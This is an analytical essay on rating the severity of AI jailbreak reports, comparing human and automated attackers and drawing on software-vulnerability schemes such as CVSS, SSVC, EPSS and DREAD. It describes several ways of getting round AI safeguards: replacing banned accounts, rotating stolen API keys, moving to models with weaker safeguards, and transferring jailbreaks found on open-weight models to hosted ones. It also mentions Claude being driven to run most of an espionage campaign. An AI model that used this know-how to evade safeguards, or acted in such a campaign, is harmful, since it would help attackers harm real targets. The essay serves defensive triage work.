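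Machine search is cheap in labor, but on a hosted model it costs accounts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the success, the chance of succeeding before the first ban is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

An attacker who replaces each banned account and keeps going will lose (1 − *p*)*d* / *p* accounts, on average, before succeeding. Some invented numbers show how quickly this grows:

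| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Chance of success before the first ban | Average accounts lost before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 200 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| 1 in 200 | 20% | 2% | 40 |

Automating the attack doesn't improve any of these figures. It saves the attacker an afternoon of typing, but the attacker still loses at least as many accounts as they would by hand. There is therefore good reason to keep lowering the severity scores of flaws that take retries to exploit, whether a person or a program makes the attempts.

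A ban hurts less when the attacker can easily replace the account, and many attackers seem able to. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try to use a public script that registers premium accounts automatically, including the text-message verification. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba ran its distillation campaign through two large pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, so losing forty accounts would hardly matter to an operation of that size.

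Individuals can also get around bans. A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's software rotated among the keys, so its requests blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic now sometimes requires users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, which should make replacement accounts harder to get, but a stolen key is tied to a real customer's identity.

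Better evidence that blocking works comes from Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, which tried to extract Fable 5's hacking abilities and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards made the attack more trouble than it was worth for a well-funded company with software and plenty of accounts, but they also diverted it to other models.

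The main objection to the argument from detection comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Developers can't monitor or ban someone using a downloaded copy, so an attacker can search it for jailbreaks for as long as their computing budget lasts. If a jailbreak found that way also works on a hosted model, the attacker may need only a few attempts there.

Downloaded models are also getting better at the persistent work that a search requires. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) reports on tests by the security company XBOW in which cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, performed strongly on many hacking tasks. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said that these models sometimes overtake the leading ones because users can afford to run them for longer. He said that six months earlier, an open-source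 model would have got lost on a long task. XBOW tested attacks on software, not on AI safeguards, so the results show only that cheap models can now keep working at a hard problem.

An attacker can't privately test attacks against a hosted model's classifiers, because they are separate systems that the developer doesn't release. Some of the search therefore has to happen where the developer can see it, and the account costs in the table apply to that part. The argument from detection is strongest for models with good classifiers, and it fails for open-weight models themselves, where retries take only time and computing power.

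### Scarce staff time

A developer's staff can't work on every report at once, so they need ratings that separate urgent reports from those that can wait. If raters assume an attacker with unlimited automated help, almost every jailbreak becomes easy to find and use. Two of the four CJS axes would then have nearly the same value for every report and would no longer help staff decide which to handle first.

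Pressure on staff is likely to grow. Gleave notes that anyone can submit to Anthropic's program for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, which is good for openness but may also bring in more reports. Elsewhere, reports already go unanswered. In October 2025, Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave suspects that fear of legal liability may contribute to such silence, so we can't attribute it entirely to a lack of staff.

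The order in which staff handle reports matters more when fixes take longer. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave disagrees, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, misplacing a report in the queue could leave a serious flaw open for months. The order matters less if Gleave is right, because staff can get through more of the queue.

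But a difference between two scores is useful only if it predicts something. Suppose one jailbreak took its finder a day and another took three months. Handling the quick one first is sensible if other people are likely to find it sooner. If a program would find both overnight, the scores still differ, but staff who follow them will start with the wrong report half the time. Staff could instead sort by capability gain and breadth, which would still separate many reports even if finding flaws took no effort. Effort should therefore count toward the rating only to the extent that it still slows attackers down, which depends partly on how much effort searches are measured to take.

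### The cost of overrating

Overrating a flaw can also do harm. A high rating for a jailbreak puts pressure on the developer to block more requests, many of which come from defenders. Anthropic already expects Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing (authorized attacks that check a system's security), red teaming and bug bounty work, although it accepts that security professionals do these things daily. It says it will continue until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. The classifiers' safety margin also catches many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. A more drastic response does more harm, as when the Fable 5 shutdown left every customer without the model for over two weeks.

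Blocking can also hurt defenders more than attackers. Zhipu's staff switched to other models when Fable 5 stopped being useful, and the virology platform's software forwarded refused requests automatically. A hospital security team whose employer has approved only one model may have no alternative. Anthropic argues that if many available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. On that view, if raters give a jailbreak a high score because a program could find it, without considering what it adds to existing tools, they may encourage a response that mainly hurts defenders.

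Underrating a flaw can also do harm, and for the most dangerous capabilities that harm could be much larger and irreversible. Preventing a chemical attack would justify blocking security work for a few weeks. The argument against overrating is therefore much stronger for a jailbreak that finds ordinary software bugs than for one that gives instructions for a weapon. Developers also shouldn't be the only ones deciding what counts as overrating because, as Gleave points out, they like to advertise how well their models stand up to outside testing.

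Moreover, the damage comes from the response to a rating, not the rating itself, and a developer can choose the response separately. It could rate a flaw High and still fix it narrowly, without widening its classifiers or withdrawing the model. In practice, the two are hard to separate because deadlines often depend on the rating. But the officials behind the Fable 5 shutdown acted without any agreed scale, so it is far from clear that a lower rating would have stopped them.

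## The case for assuming an automated attacker

An attacker can look for a jailbreak by hand or run a program to do it, and will usually choose whichever takes less effort. A rating based on the effort of searching by hand is therefore accurate only if no available program could find the jailbreak with less. Raters can seldom be sure of that, which is a good argument for assuming by default that attackers use a capable search program.

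The clearest published statements of this view concern ordinary software. Secure Ideas, a security consultancy, argues that counting attack complexity and attacker sophistication, as common risk frameworks do, has become "dangerously obsolete" in most scenarios. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier* argues that scores should reflect "how quickly an attacker could act, not how skilled they must be". Rapid7 describes vulnerability standards, including CVSS, as built for human speed. Secure Ideas and Rapid7 both sell security services, so they benefit if customers think their existing defenses no longer work. The criticism also fits CVSS rather poorly, because its base score already assumes a fully informed attacker, but it fits AI schemes that count human effort much better.

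### Discoverability in DREAD

Software teams faced a similar choice more than twenty years ago with DREAD, a scheme for ranking threats that began at Microsoft. The University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team with starting it, and Michael Howard and David LeBlanc with publishing it in a 2003 book. A rater gives each threat up to 10 points each for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the Wisconsin version, a flaw gets 0 for discoverability if it is hard to find, 8 if it is already public, and 10 if anyone can see it in a web address bar or form.

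According to the security company Cyral, discoverability was always 10 in the original DREAD scheme, and many later users kept that convention. Cyral explains that many security professionals think people can discover any vulnerability with enough effort, and it links the term to "security through obscurity", relying on secrecy for protection. It prefers to capture anything useful about discoverability under reproducibility and exploitability. Howard argued similarly in CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* that leaving a flaw unfixed is rarely correct, because somebody may discover it and the team will then have to fix it anyway.

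OpenStack's *OSSA Metrics*, written for an open-source cloud computing project, sets discoverability to 10 even for flaws reported privately, but Anthropic's draft scale gives zero when a trusted reporter keeps a jailbreak confidential.

Taking the judgment away from raters also guards against a common bias. In *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, threat-modeling specialist Adam Shostack observes that people tend to underestimate how easily others could find bugs in their own product. Developers who rate jailbreaks of their own models are in the same position.

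### Ratings that go stale

Shostack's main complaint about discoverability is that it changes. A flaw might deserve a 1 on Monday and a 10 on Tuesday, after someone posts it to a public mailing list. DREAD averages five scores, so the flaw's overall score would rise by (10 − 1)/5 = 1.8. A rise from 5.5 to 7.3, for instance, would take it past 6.5, which Shostack uses as an example of a threshold for fixing things. According to Shostack, Microsoft repeatedly found that DREAD's results differed from the ranking it used for bugs reported from outside, and the company switched to a "bug bar", a set of fixed severity criteria.

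Cheaper search has the same effect as publication, only more slowly. Suppose a jailbreak costs *C* to find today, the cost halves every *h* months, and an attacker can spend *B*. The attacker can afford the search after

*h* × log₂(*C* / *B*) months

If a hypothetical attack costs $8,000 and the cost halves every six months, it will reach $1,000 in 18 months. Real costs probably fall in jumps, when someone works out a new method. CNAS reports that in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defenses withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger automated method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' defenses, so we can't treat the figures as one falling cost. But a rater who wrote "months of specialist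 work" in January might well have had to revise that estimate by April.

Low ratings are the most likely to become outdated, because developers don't hurry to fix the flaws that receive them. A High rating that prompts a fix within a month has little time to become wrong. The problem is worse for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a flaw may remain in those copies for as long as anyone uses them.

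Ratings can also become too high, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. If other models catch up quickly, a jailbreak may lose its value to attackers before it becomes easy to find. A rater therefore has to consider how long the flaw will stay open and what attackers will have by then, which is harder than assuming the worst.

Evidence from ordinary software is mixed on how fast AI is changing attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Lbath, Suri and colleagues agree in *SoK* (2026) that AI agents can find and validate vulnerabilities in real software without human help, and that open-weight models can now do so too. Yet in a decade of public records they found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. Both findings could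 be right if attackers exploit more flaws but take about as long over each one. The time from disclosure to attack also doesn't measure how hard the flaw was to find. Still, the lack of change is a reason not to assume that attackers use every capability as soon as it exists.

### Retries and skill

Automation removes some kinds of effort before others. Someone looking for a jailbreak has to think of an approach, reword it, submit it and judge the answer. Resubmitting takes no insight, so it can be automated first. Judging is often easy to automate too, since refusals are usually obvious and 0DIN already scores the content of answers with automated tests. Thinking of a new approach is harder to automate.

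Anthropic's June outline lowered the severity score for jailbreaks that needed skilled prompting or many retries. On this argument, a rater might reasonably still deduct for a jailbreak that needs a new idea, but should deduct little or nothing for having to try the same idea two hundred times.

Skill may also be a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each attacker a risk score in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, their study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. Technical sophistication correlated with the rest of the score at only *r* = 0.28, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The most dangerous attacker used 30 recognized hacking techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk attackers did, but stood out by building software that let Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign by itself, with a person setting the direction.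 However, Guru and colleagues measured hacking skill, and skill at jailbreaking might predict more.

Programs may be starting to do some of the skilled work too. Matt Fredrikson runs Gray Swan AI, a company that holds large public contests in breaking AI systems. In CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, he discusses training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. He also describes jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading ones, which weakens the argument from account bans.

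### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, sets out a proof that no finite set of guardrails stops every adversarial prompt. The proof, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

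The first version assumes an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It treats guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It also needs the number of forbidden prompts to be infinite. Vassilev shows this by noting that anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front, so there is no longest one. The argument then runs as follows:

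1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of that statement for some *x*. The program then outputs that *x*.
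3. This search program is short. Only the number *n* in it grows, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n*.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* would have output *x*, contradicting what the checker had just verified. The search therefore never succeeds, and there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify.

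Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this doesn't follow from the four steps above alone. The statements that defeat the checker are about the lengths of programs, and a guardrail could block a prompt without using any information about program length. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would let no attack through. The conclusion follows only if guardrails must also let acceptable prompts pass and can recognize forbidden ones only by proof.

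Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any string of text, a guard checking its output can block everything that breaks a policy and allow everything else if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks that policy. For some policies, such as one forbidding every program that would ever perform a harmful action, no such algorithm exists.

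Real models have limits on length, and the two papers' results for this case are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Vassilev's second theorem extends the result to finite prompts, assuming there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. Amer and colleagues point out that with a length limit, a perfect guard exists in principle. Both can be true because the perfect guard might be a list of forbidden outputs too long for anyone to write.

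*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a related, computer-checked result that doesn't depend on infinite sets. It applies to defenses that rewrite dangerous prompts and leave safe ones alone. If such a defense makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, because it rewrites each dangerous prompt as a safe prompt that somebody could also have typed directly. Complete protection is possible in this setting, but the model then receives the same input for some different requests.

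Raters should therefore expect every widely useful model to have some jailbreak. They can tell a well-defended model from a badly defended one by the resources needed to find a jailbreak, but not by whether one exists. A jailbreak report gives the rater an upper limit on those resources, which is what the finder used. In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". To check whether a developer has reached that state, someone has to estimate the fewest resources an attacker would need to find an exploit, including by automated search.

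The proof doesn't show that machine searches are cheap. Vassilev notes that it gives attackers no method, and Amer and colleagues say that their own results don't determine the likelihood or cost of a successful attack. Their formula for expected loss shows why the choice of attacker matters. If a fraction *α* of uses come from an adversary, each of these uses gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and each success causes a loss of at least *λ*, then the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*. Suppose one use in a million is hostile and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected loss per use is 10 cents if the attacker succeeds 1 percent of the time and $9 if the attacker succeeds 90 percent of the time. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules as a tolerated error rate against "a stated adversary", though they don't say that the adversary should be a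 machine.

### Specifying the automated attacker

The term "automated attacker" is too vague on its own, because it covers both a student's script that runs for ten minutes and a government's search that runs for a year. Two raters would need to settle at least six things before they could expect to agree.

| What to fix | Why it changes the result | An invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking model | A better model needs fewer attempts, and one with strong safeguards may refuse the job | The best open-weight model on the day of the rating |
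| Number of attempts | Even an unreliable technique works eventually | 20,000 |
| Money | Each attempt costs something | $1,000, at 2 cents per attempt |
| Time | A slow search may finish after the developer has fixed the flaw | 24 hours, at ten attempts per minute |
| Feedback | A program can improve faster if it can tell a near miss from a complete failure | The model's answers and refusals only |
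| Account bans | Failed attempts may end the search early | 20 accounts, with a 2 percent chance that a failure leads to a ban |

The strictest limit determines how many attempts the attacker can make. With these settings, the attacker could pay for 50,000 attempts but has time for only 14,400 in 24 hours. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 94 percent on a downloaded model, where nobody can ban the attacker. On a hosted model, the 20 accounts last for only about 1,000 attempts on average before they are banned, and the chance falls to about 18 percent. A rater could therefore assume an automated attacker and still give the developer credit for catching and banning attackers.

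Feedback may matter more than the budget. CNAS explains that closed models used to be hard to attack because outsiders couldn't see their internal workings. AISI's February method gets a usable score from the model's responses alone, so the search can improve as it goes. Attempts are then no longer independent, so the calculation above would underestimate the attacker.

In its short description of the results, CNAS gives hours and attempts for Anthropic's January test and hours for AISI's work on GPT-5.5, but it doesn't give spending for either or say whether the testers risked losing their accounts. A rater couldn't use these figures to decide which model would cost a criminal more to break.

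### Whether every flaw becomes critical

Critics may reply that if machines can find every flaw, every report will get the top rating and staff will have no way to prioritize them. OpenStack provides a small historical test of this objection, because it used DREAD to score three of its own past flaws with discoverability fixed at 10.

| Flaw | DREAD score | Average without discoverability | Importance OpenStack had assigned |
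|---|---|---|---|
| A search for servers by address freezes the network service | 7.0 | 6.25 | Medium |
| An oversized disk image fills the host's disk | 6.8 | 6.0 | Critical |
| Some users can read passwords in a configuration file | 7.4 | 6.75 | Medium |

The fixed term raised all three scores and shrank the gaps between them by a fifth, but it couldn't change their order because it was the same for every flaw. The flaw that OpenStack had called Critical came last, and it would also have come last if discoverability had been left out. None of the scores came near 10, because the other four terms still varied. Three flaws are very few, but the arithmetic is the same for any number.

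Anthropic's scale also guards against this problem by keeping a jailbreak with no capability gain at CJS-0, however easily a program could find it. Scores above that level would still rise, and organizations that tie deadlines to labels would have to redraw the boundaries between labels or face more urgent reports than they can handle. How closely real scores would cluster depends on the scale's weights.

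The objection is also much weaker if the rating assumes an attacker with a stated budget instead of fixing the term at its maximum. A 24-hour, $1,000 search will find a way to exploit some flaws but not others, and staff can sort reports by the result. If such a search did succeed on almost every reported flaw, the equal scores would be accurate.

### An attacker that changes with each model release

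If raters assume the best attacking model available, each new release could change the rating of every open flaw. Two reports rated six months apart would no longer be comparable, and a developer could meet a deadline in March and then find that the flaw had become more serious in April. Shostack lists stability among the properties a team might want in a bug ranking, and DREAD's fixed 10 at least provided that.

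Anthropic's scale already uses a changing baseline for capability gain. Using one for search too would treat the attacker's hacking tools and jailbreaking tools alike. Ratings could stay comparable if the scale's maintainer defined a reference attacker, kept it for six months or a year, and required raters to state the version they used, just as analysts distinguish CVSS 3.1 from CVSS 4.0 scores.

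An automated attacker is also easier to update than a human one. A developer can run a new version of a search program against all its unfixed flaws, whereas a researcher who has already found a jailbreak can't search for it again without knowing the answer. Repeated searches would cost money, and somebody would have to keep the program secure because it would be a working attack tool. On a hosted model, an outside rater would also need the developer's permission to run it without getting banned.

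## The case for rating automation separately

Raters could avoid choosing between a human and an automated attacker by basing the severity score only on the harm a flaw permits. A separate field, or a curve of success against cost, would record how easily software can find or exploit the flaw. When attack tools improved, the developer would update that entry without changing the severity score.

Combining harm and ease of attack into one total can hide differences that affect how a developer should respond. Suppose a scheme gives up to 5 points for each. A jailbreak that unlocks weapon designs but takes months to find might get 5 for harm and 1 for ease, while a one-line jailbreak that unlocks mild insults might get 1 for harm and 5 for ease. Both total 6, but the developer should fix the weapons jailbreak before searching for it gets easier, and could reasonably ignore the insults.

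Separate entries would also narrow disputes about how hard a jailbreak is to find. A researcher and a developer could agree on its severity immediately, then run a search program to test how easily it can be found.

The harm score could still fall as attackers' other tools improved, as it does on Anthropic's draft scale. A developer who wanted a fixed score would have to rate absolute harm, and would lose the comparison with weaker models that made the Amazon finding look minor.

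For AI models, this view is mostly an extrapolation from ordinary software, where security teams already record severity, ease of automation and likelihood of attack separately.

### "Automatable" in CVSS and SSVC

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists Automatable as one of six optional "supplemental" metrics in CVSS 4.0, none of which changes the score. The analyst decides whether attackers could automate four steps across multiple targets: reconnaissance (finding vulnerable systems), weaponization (preparing the attack), delivery and exploitation. CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)* lists the possible answers as Yes, No and Not Defined, and its examples of a Yes include a flaw that a computer worm could use to spread.

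The same question affects the outcome in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree documented by CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA (2022), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a version with five questions about a flaw: whether anyone is exploiting it, its technical impact, whether attackers can automate exploitation, how widely the organization's essential work depends on the affected system, and the effect on public well-being. An analyst's answers lead to one of four actions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

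SSVC can also combine automation with the value of the targets. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* calls the combination "utility", meaning how much an attacker gains from a campaign relative to the effort. Attackers may still pursue a flaw they must exploit by hand if each success reaches a system rich in resources.

To answer Yes, an analyst needs a plausible sketch of how to automate all four steps despite widely deployed defenses. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* accepts convincing pseudocode, so nobody has to build a working attack. Flaws that let an attacker run code remotely normally get a Yes. The analyst can answer No as soon as one step can't plausibly be automated, for example because a person has to direct the preparation for each target. A No means the analyst can't sketch a plausible route, though automation may still be conceivable.

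CERT/CC intends the automation fields in CVSS and SSVC to be interchangeable. But entering Yes in both could make the SSVC outcome more urgent without changing the CVSS score. A separate field therefore affects priorities only if somebody uses it to make decisions.

### Likelihood of attack in EPSS

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), the 30-day measure of likelihood. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST recalculates the scores daily with a machine learning model. The inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and any public exploit code. Each score is a probability from 0 to 1, with no labels such as High or Critical. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, points out that this is the probability of an attempt against some system somewhere. A score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that a particular hospital has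 a 10 percent chance of attack.

EPSS and CVSS often disagree. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues that found no clear correlation between them. It also cites Koscinski and colleagues, who compared four systems, including CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found weak agreement. We would expect weak agreement if the systems measure different things, though errors in any of them would also reduce it. *FORGE* (2026) criticizes EPSS for relying on the existence of exploit code, mostly without verifying that the code works. Even so, Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS version 3 can help organizations cover the same risk with an eighth of the effort of CVSS-based strategies.

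Building an EPSS for jailbreaks would be difficult. EPSS is trained on attacks that security companies observe across many networks, whereas attacks on a hosted AI model appear mainly in the developer's own logs. Developers would have to pool those logs, and they would still have no records of attacks on downloaded models. EPSS also can't replace a field for automation, because attackers may ignore a flaw whose exploitation is trivial to automate if they have nothing to gain from it.

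### How BOD 26-04 changed federal deadlines

Under CISA's *BOD 19-02*, US civilian agencies had 15 days to fix a Critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a High one. CISA took those labels from CVSS, although it acknowledged that base scores alone were "insufficient to drive prioritization". In June 2026 it replaced the rule with *BOD 26-04*, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, and have until about December 7 to start meeting the new deadlines in every case.

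CISA now bases each deadline on four facts: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), whether attackers can automate every step of exploitation, and whether they would gain partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. The table below pairs them to isolate the effect of automation.

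| In KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Control gained | Deadline if not automatable | Deadline if automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with a check for intruders |
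| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with a check for intruders | 3 days, with a check for intruders |

Automation shortens the deadline in six of the eight pairs. If we instead pair the rows by how much control an attacker gains, going from partial to total control shortens the deadline in only four. By this count, ease of automation affects federal deadlines more often than the amount of control does.

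The change in deadlines can be large. Under the old rule, two High-rated flaws on public systems both had a 30-day deadline if neither was in the KEV catalog. Now the deadline is 3 days for a flaw that is automatable and gives total control, and 60 days for one that is not automatable and gives partial control.

Even flaws already under attack can get different deadlines. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), CISA added six such flaws to its catalog on August 26 and gave agencies until August 29 to fix two of them and until September 9 to fix the other four.

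Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that deadlines can also change with the facts. If an agency takes a system off the internet, the deadline for fixing an automatable flaw that gives total control and isn't in the catalog goes from 3 days to 60. The fix becomes less urgent even though the flaw is just as severe.

BOD 26-04 shows that a government can base deadlines on separate facts instead of one score. The directive is too new to show whether this prevents more break-ins.

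### A separate field for discovery

"Automatable" covers using a known flaw at scale, not searching for an unknown one. CERT/CC's examples of reconnaissance are about finding systems that have the flaw. Reconnaissance fails, for instance, if an attacker can't search the network for the vulnerable component. The wording can mislead because "reconnaissance" sounds like looking for flaws, and INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the automated process as starting with "identification".

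A universal jailbreak that works on the first try would get a Yes for automation, even if it took a long time to find. One that a person has to rewrite for every request would get a No, even if a program could find the basic idea in minutes.

Unreliable jailbreaks are harder to classify. CERT/CC allows a flaw to be rated as not automatable when default defenses make exploitation unreliable, and it treats control as partial when the chance of total control is "importantly low". A jailbreak that works once in 200 attempts might therefore be rated less urgent on both counts. If AI developers copied these definitions unchanged, they could again mark down attacks for needing retries, this time in a field meant to measure automation.

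Automated discovery needs its own field. The rater could record whether a named program, not given the technique in advance, finds the flaw within a set budget. The rater would enter "found", "not found" or "not tested", along with the program's version, the date and the cost. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* recommends similar record-keeping for EPSS, because a score without a date can mislead. OWASP's AIVSS has already drawn on SSVC, so its maintainers could add such a field alongside the existing one.

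Someone would also have to decide what counts as finding the same flaw, since a program is unlikely to produce the researcher's exact wording. A reasonable test is whether the developer's fix for the reported flaw also blocks what the program found. If any working jailbreak counted, every report about a given model would get the same answer, which would help customers compare models but wouldn't help the developer sort reports.

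### Success as a curve

A curve shows an attack's chance of success at many budgets, rather than the single one a yes-or-no field covers, so readers can look up the budget that concerns them.

The simplest curve assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

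If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 50 percent after 69 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 459. An attack that seems unreliable to someone who tries it once would therefore probably succeed for someone who runs it overnight.

Security researchers use the same calculation for periods of time. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts a 30-day EPSS score into a yearly one by setting *k* to 365/30, which turns a 30-day chance of 5 percent into a yearly chance of 46 percent. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) proposes a related metric that allows the probability to change from one period to the next. As the security company Greenbone explains, the metric multiplies the chances that nobody exploited the flaw in each past period, then subtracts the product from 1. Any errors in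 EPSS carry over into both calculations, and Mell and Spring warn that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate.

Real attempts on AI models are not independent. A model may resist some requests much more firmly than others, so a run of failures suggests that the next attempt will fail too. A search program can learn from its failures and become more likely to succeed. The developer may also notice the attempts and block the technique. In the invented cases below, the first attempt always has a 1 percent chance of success.

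| Invented case | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt, and the rest never work | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| The program learns, and its chance rises to 3% after 50 attempts | 1% | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| The developer blocks the technique after 40 attempts | 1% | 10% | 33% | 33% |

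A test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish these cases, and a test with ten would barely do so. Developers should therefore measure success at several attempt limits instead of measuring *p* once and extrapolating. If some requests are harder than others and nothing else changes, putting an average *p* into the formula always overestimates success over repeated attempts.

To estimate how likely an automated attacker is to discover a flaw, a developer could start a search program from scratch 20 times and count how many runs had found the flaw after spending $100, $1,000 and $10,000. If seven runs found it for $1,000 or less, the estimated chance of discovery at that budget would be 35 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 18 to 57 percent. That interval would apply only to the program tested, because all 20 runs share its blind spots. A different program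 might find the flaw at once.

### Users who want one number

Many users of ratings want a single number, and a manager with forty open reports is unlikely to study a curve for each. Resilient Cyber expects the same of people who use jailbreak ratings. CVSS has long let organizations adjust base scores for their own systems, but most don't.

SSVC answers this objection well because it gives users one result without requiring one score. An agency looks up four facts in CISA's table and gets a deadline. An AI developer could likewise look up the harm and the search result, and get an instruction such as "fix within a week".

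People would still have to agree on the table, which could be as contentious as agreeing on a formula, but disagreements would be easier to locate. Anyone who thinks CISA gives automation too much weight can point to the row where automation cuts 14 days to 3 and propose a different number.

### Fields left empty

Optional fields often stay empty. NIST provides base but not supplemental CVSS metrics for the US national vulnerability database, so people who rely on its assessments never see an answer for Automatable. For SSVC, CISA says it publishes the automation answer for every numbered vulnerability. But on the day CISA issued the directive, Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* put the coverage at only 45.8 percent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing data, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

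Having AI models fill in the gaps may not help much. *FORGE* cites a study in which language models answered SSVC questions from descriptions of flaws. The models consistently over-predicted and agreed poorly with experts.

A developer could fill in a discovery field by running a search instead of guessing from a description. An empty field could also count against the developer. NIST already scores missing CVSS details on a worst-case basis, and gives a vulnerability published with no details the maximum of 10.0. If "not tested" counted as "found cheaply", developers would have a good reason to run the test. The rule would penalize small developers who can't afford repeated searches, so they might need a shared testing service.

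A completed field also doesn't guarantee a careful assessment. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that anyone will make sure agencies assess risk properly after deep cuts at CISA. AI developers would test their own models and could choose a weak search program, so an outside tester should at least choose the program.

### Choosing a budget

Even with a curve showing how often searches find a flaw at each budget, someone has to decide when to act. If a $100 search almost never finds the flaw and a $100,000 search almost always does, that decision depends on which budget matters. Choosing the budget is largely the original question of which attacker to assume, moved to a later stage.

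Other separate measures have the same problem. Analysts who answer "Automatable" have to decide what counts as "reliably", and EPSS users have to pick a cut-off. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* cites a test in which a cut-off of 0.088 gave a true-positive rate of 48.89 percent, so it missed about half of the flaws it should have caught. A lower cut-off would have missed fewer but created more work.

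But it's better to choose the budget at this stage, because the choice can then depend on the harm. If a jailbreak finds ordinary software bugs, a developer might act only if a $1,000 search can discover it, but might act on one that gives instructions for a chemical weapon even if discovery costs $1 million. A rater who has to assume the same attacker for every report can't make that distinction.

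The developer could also set these budgets in advance instead of arguing about the attacker with each researcher who reports a flaw. It might choose budgets that let it ignore inconvenient findings, but if it published the curves, a hospital or a government could apply a stricter budget to the same measurements.

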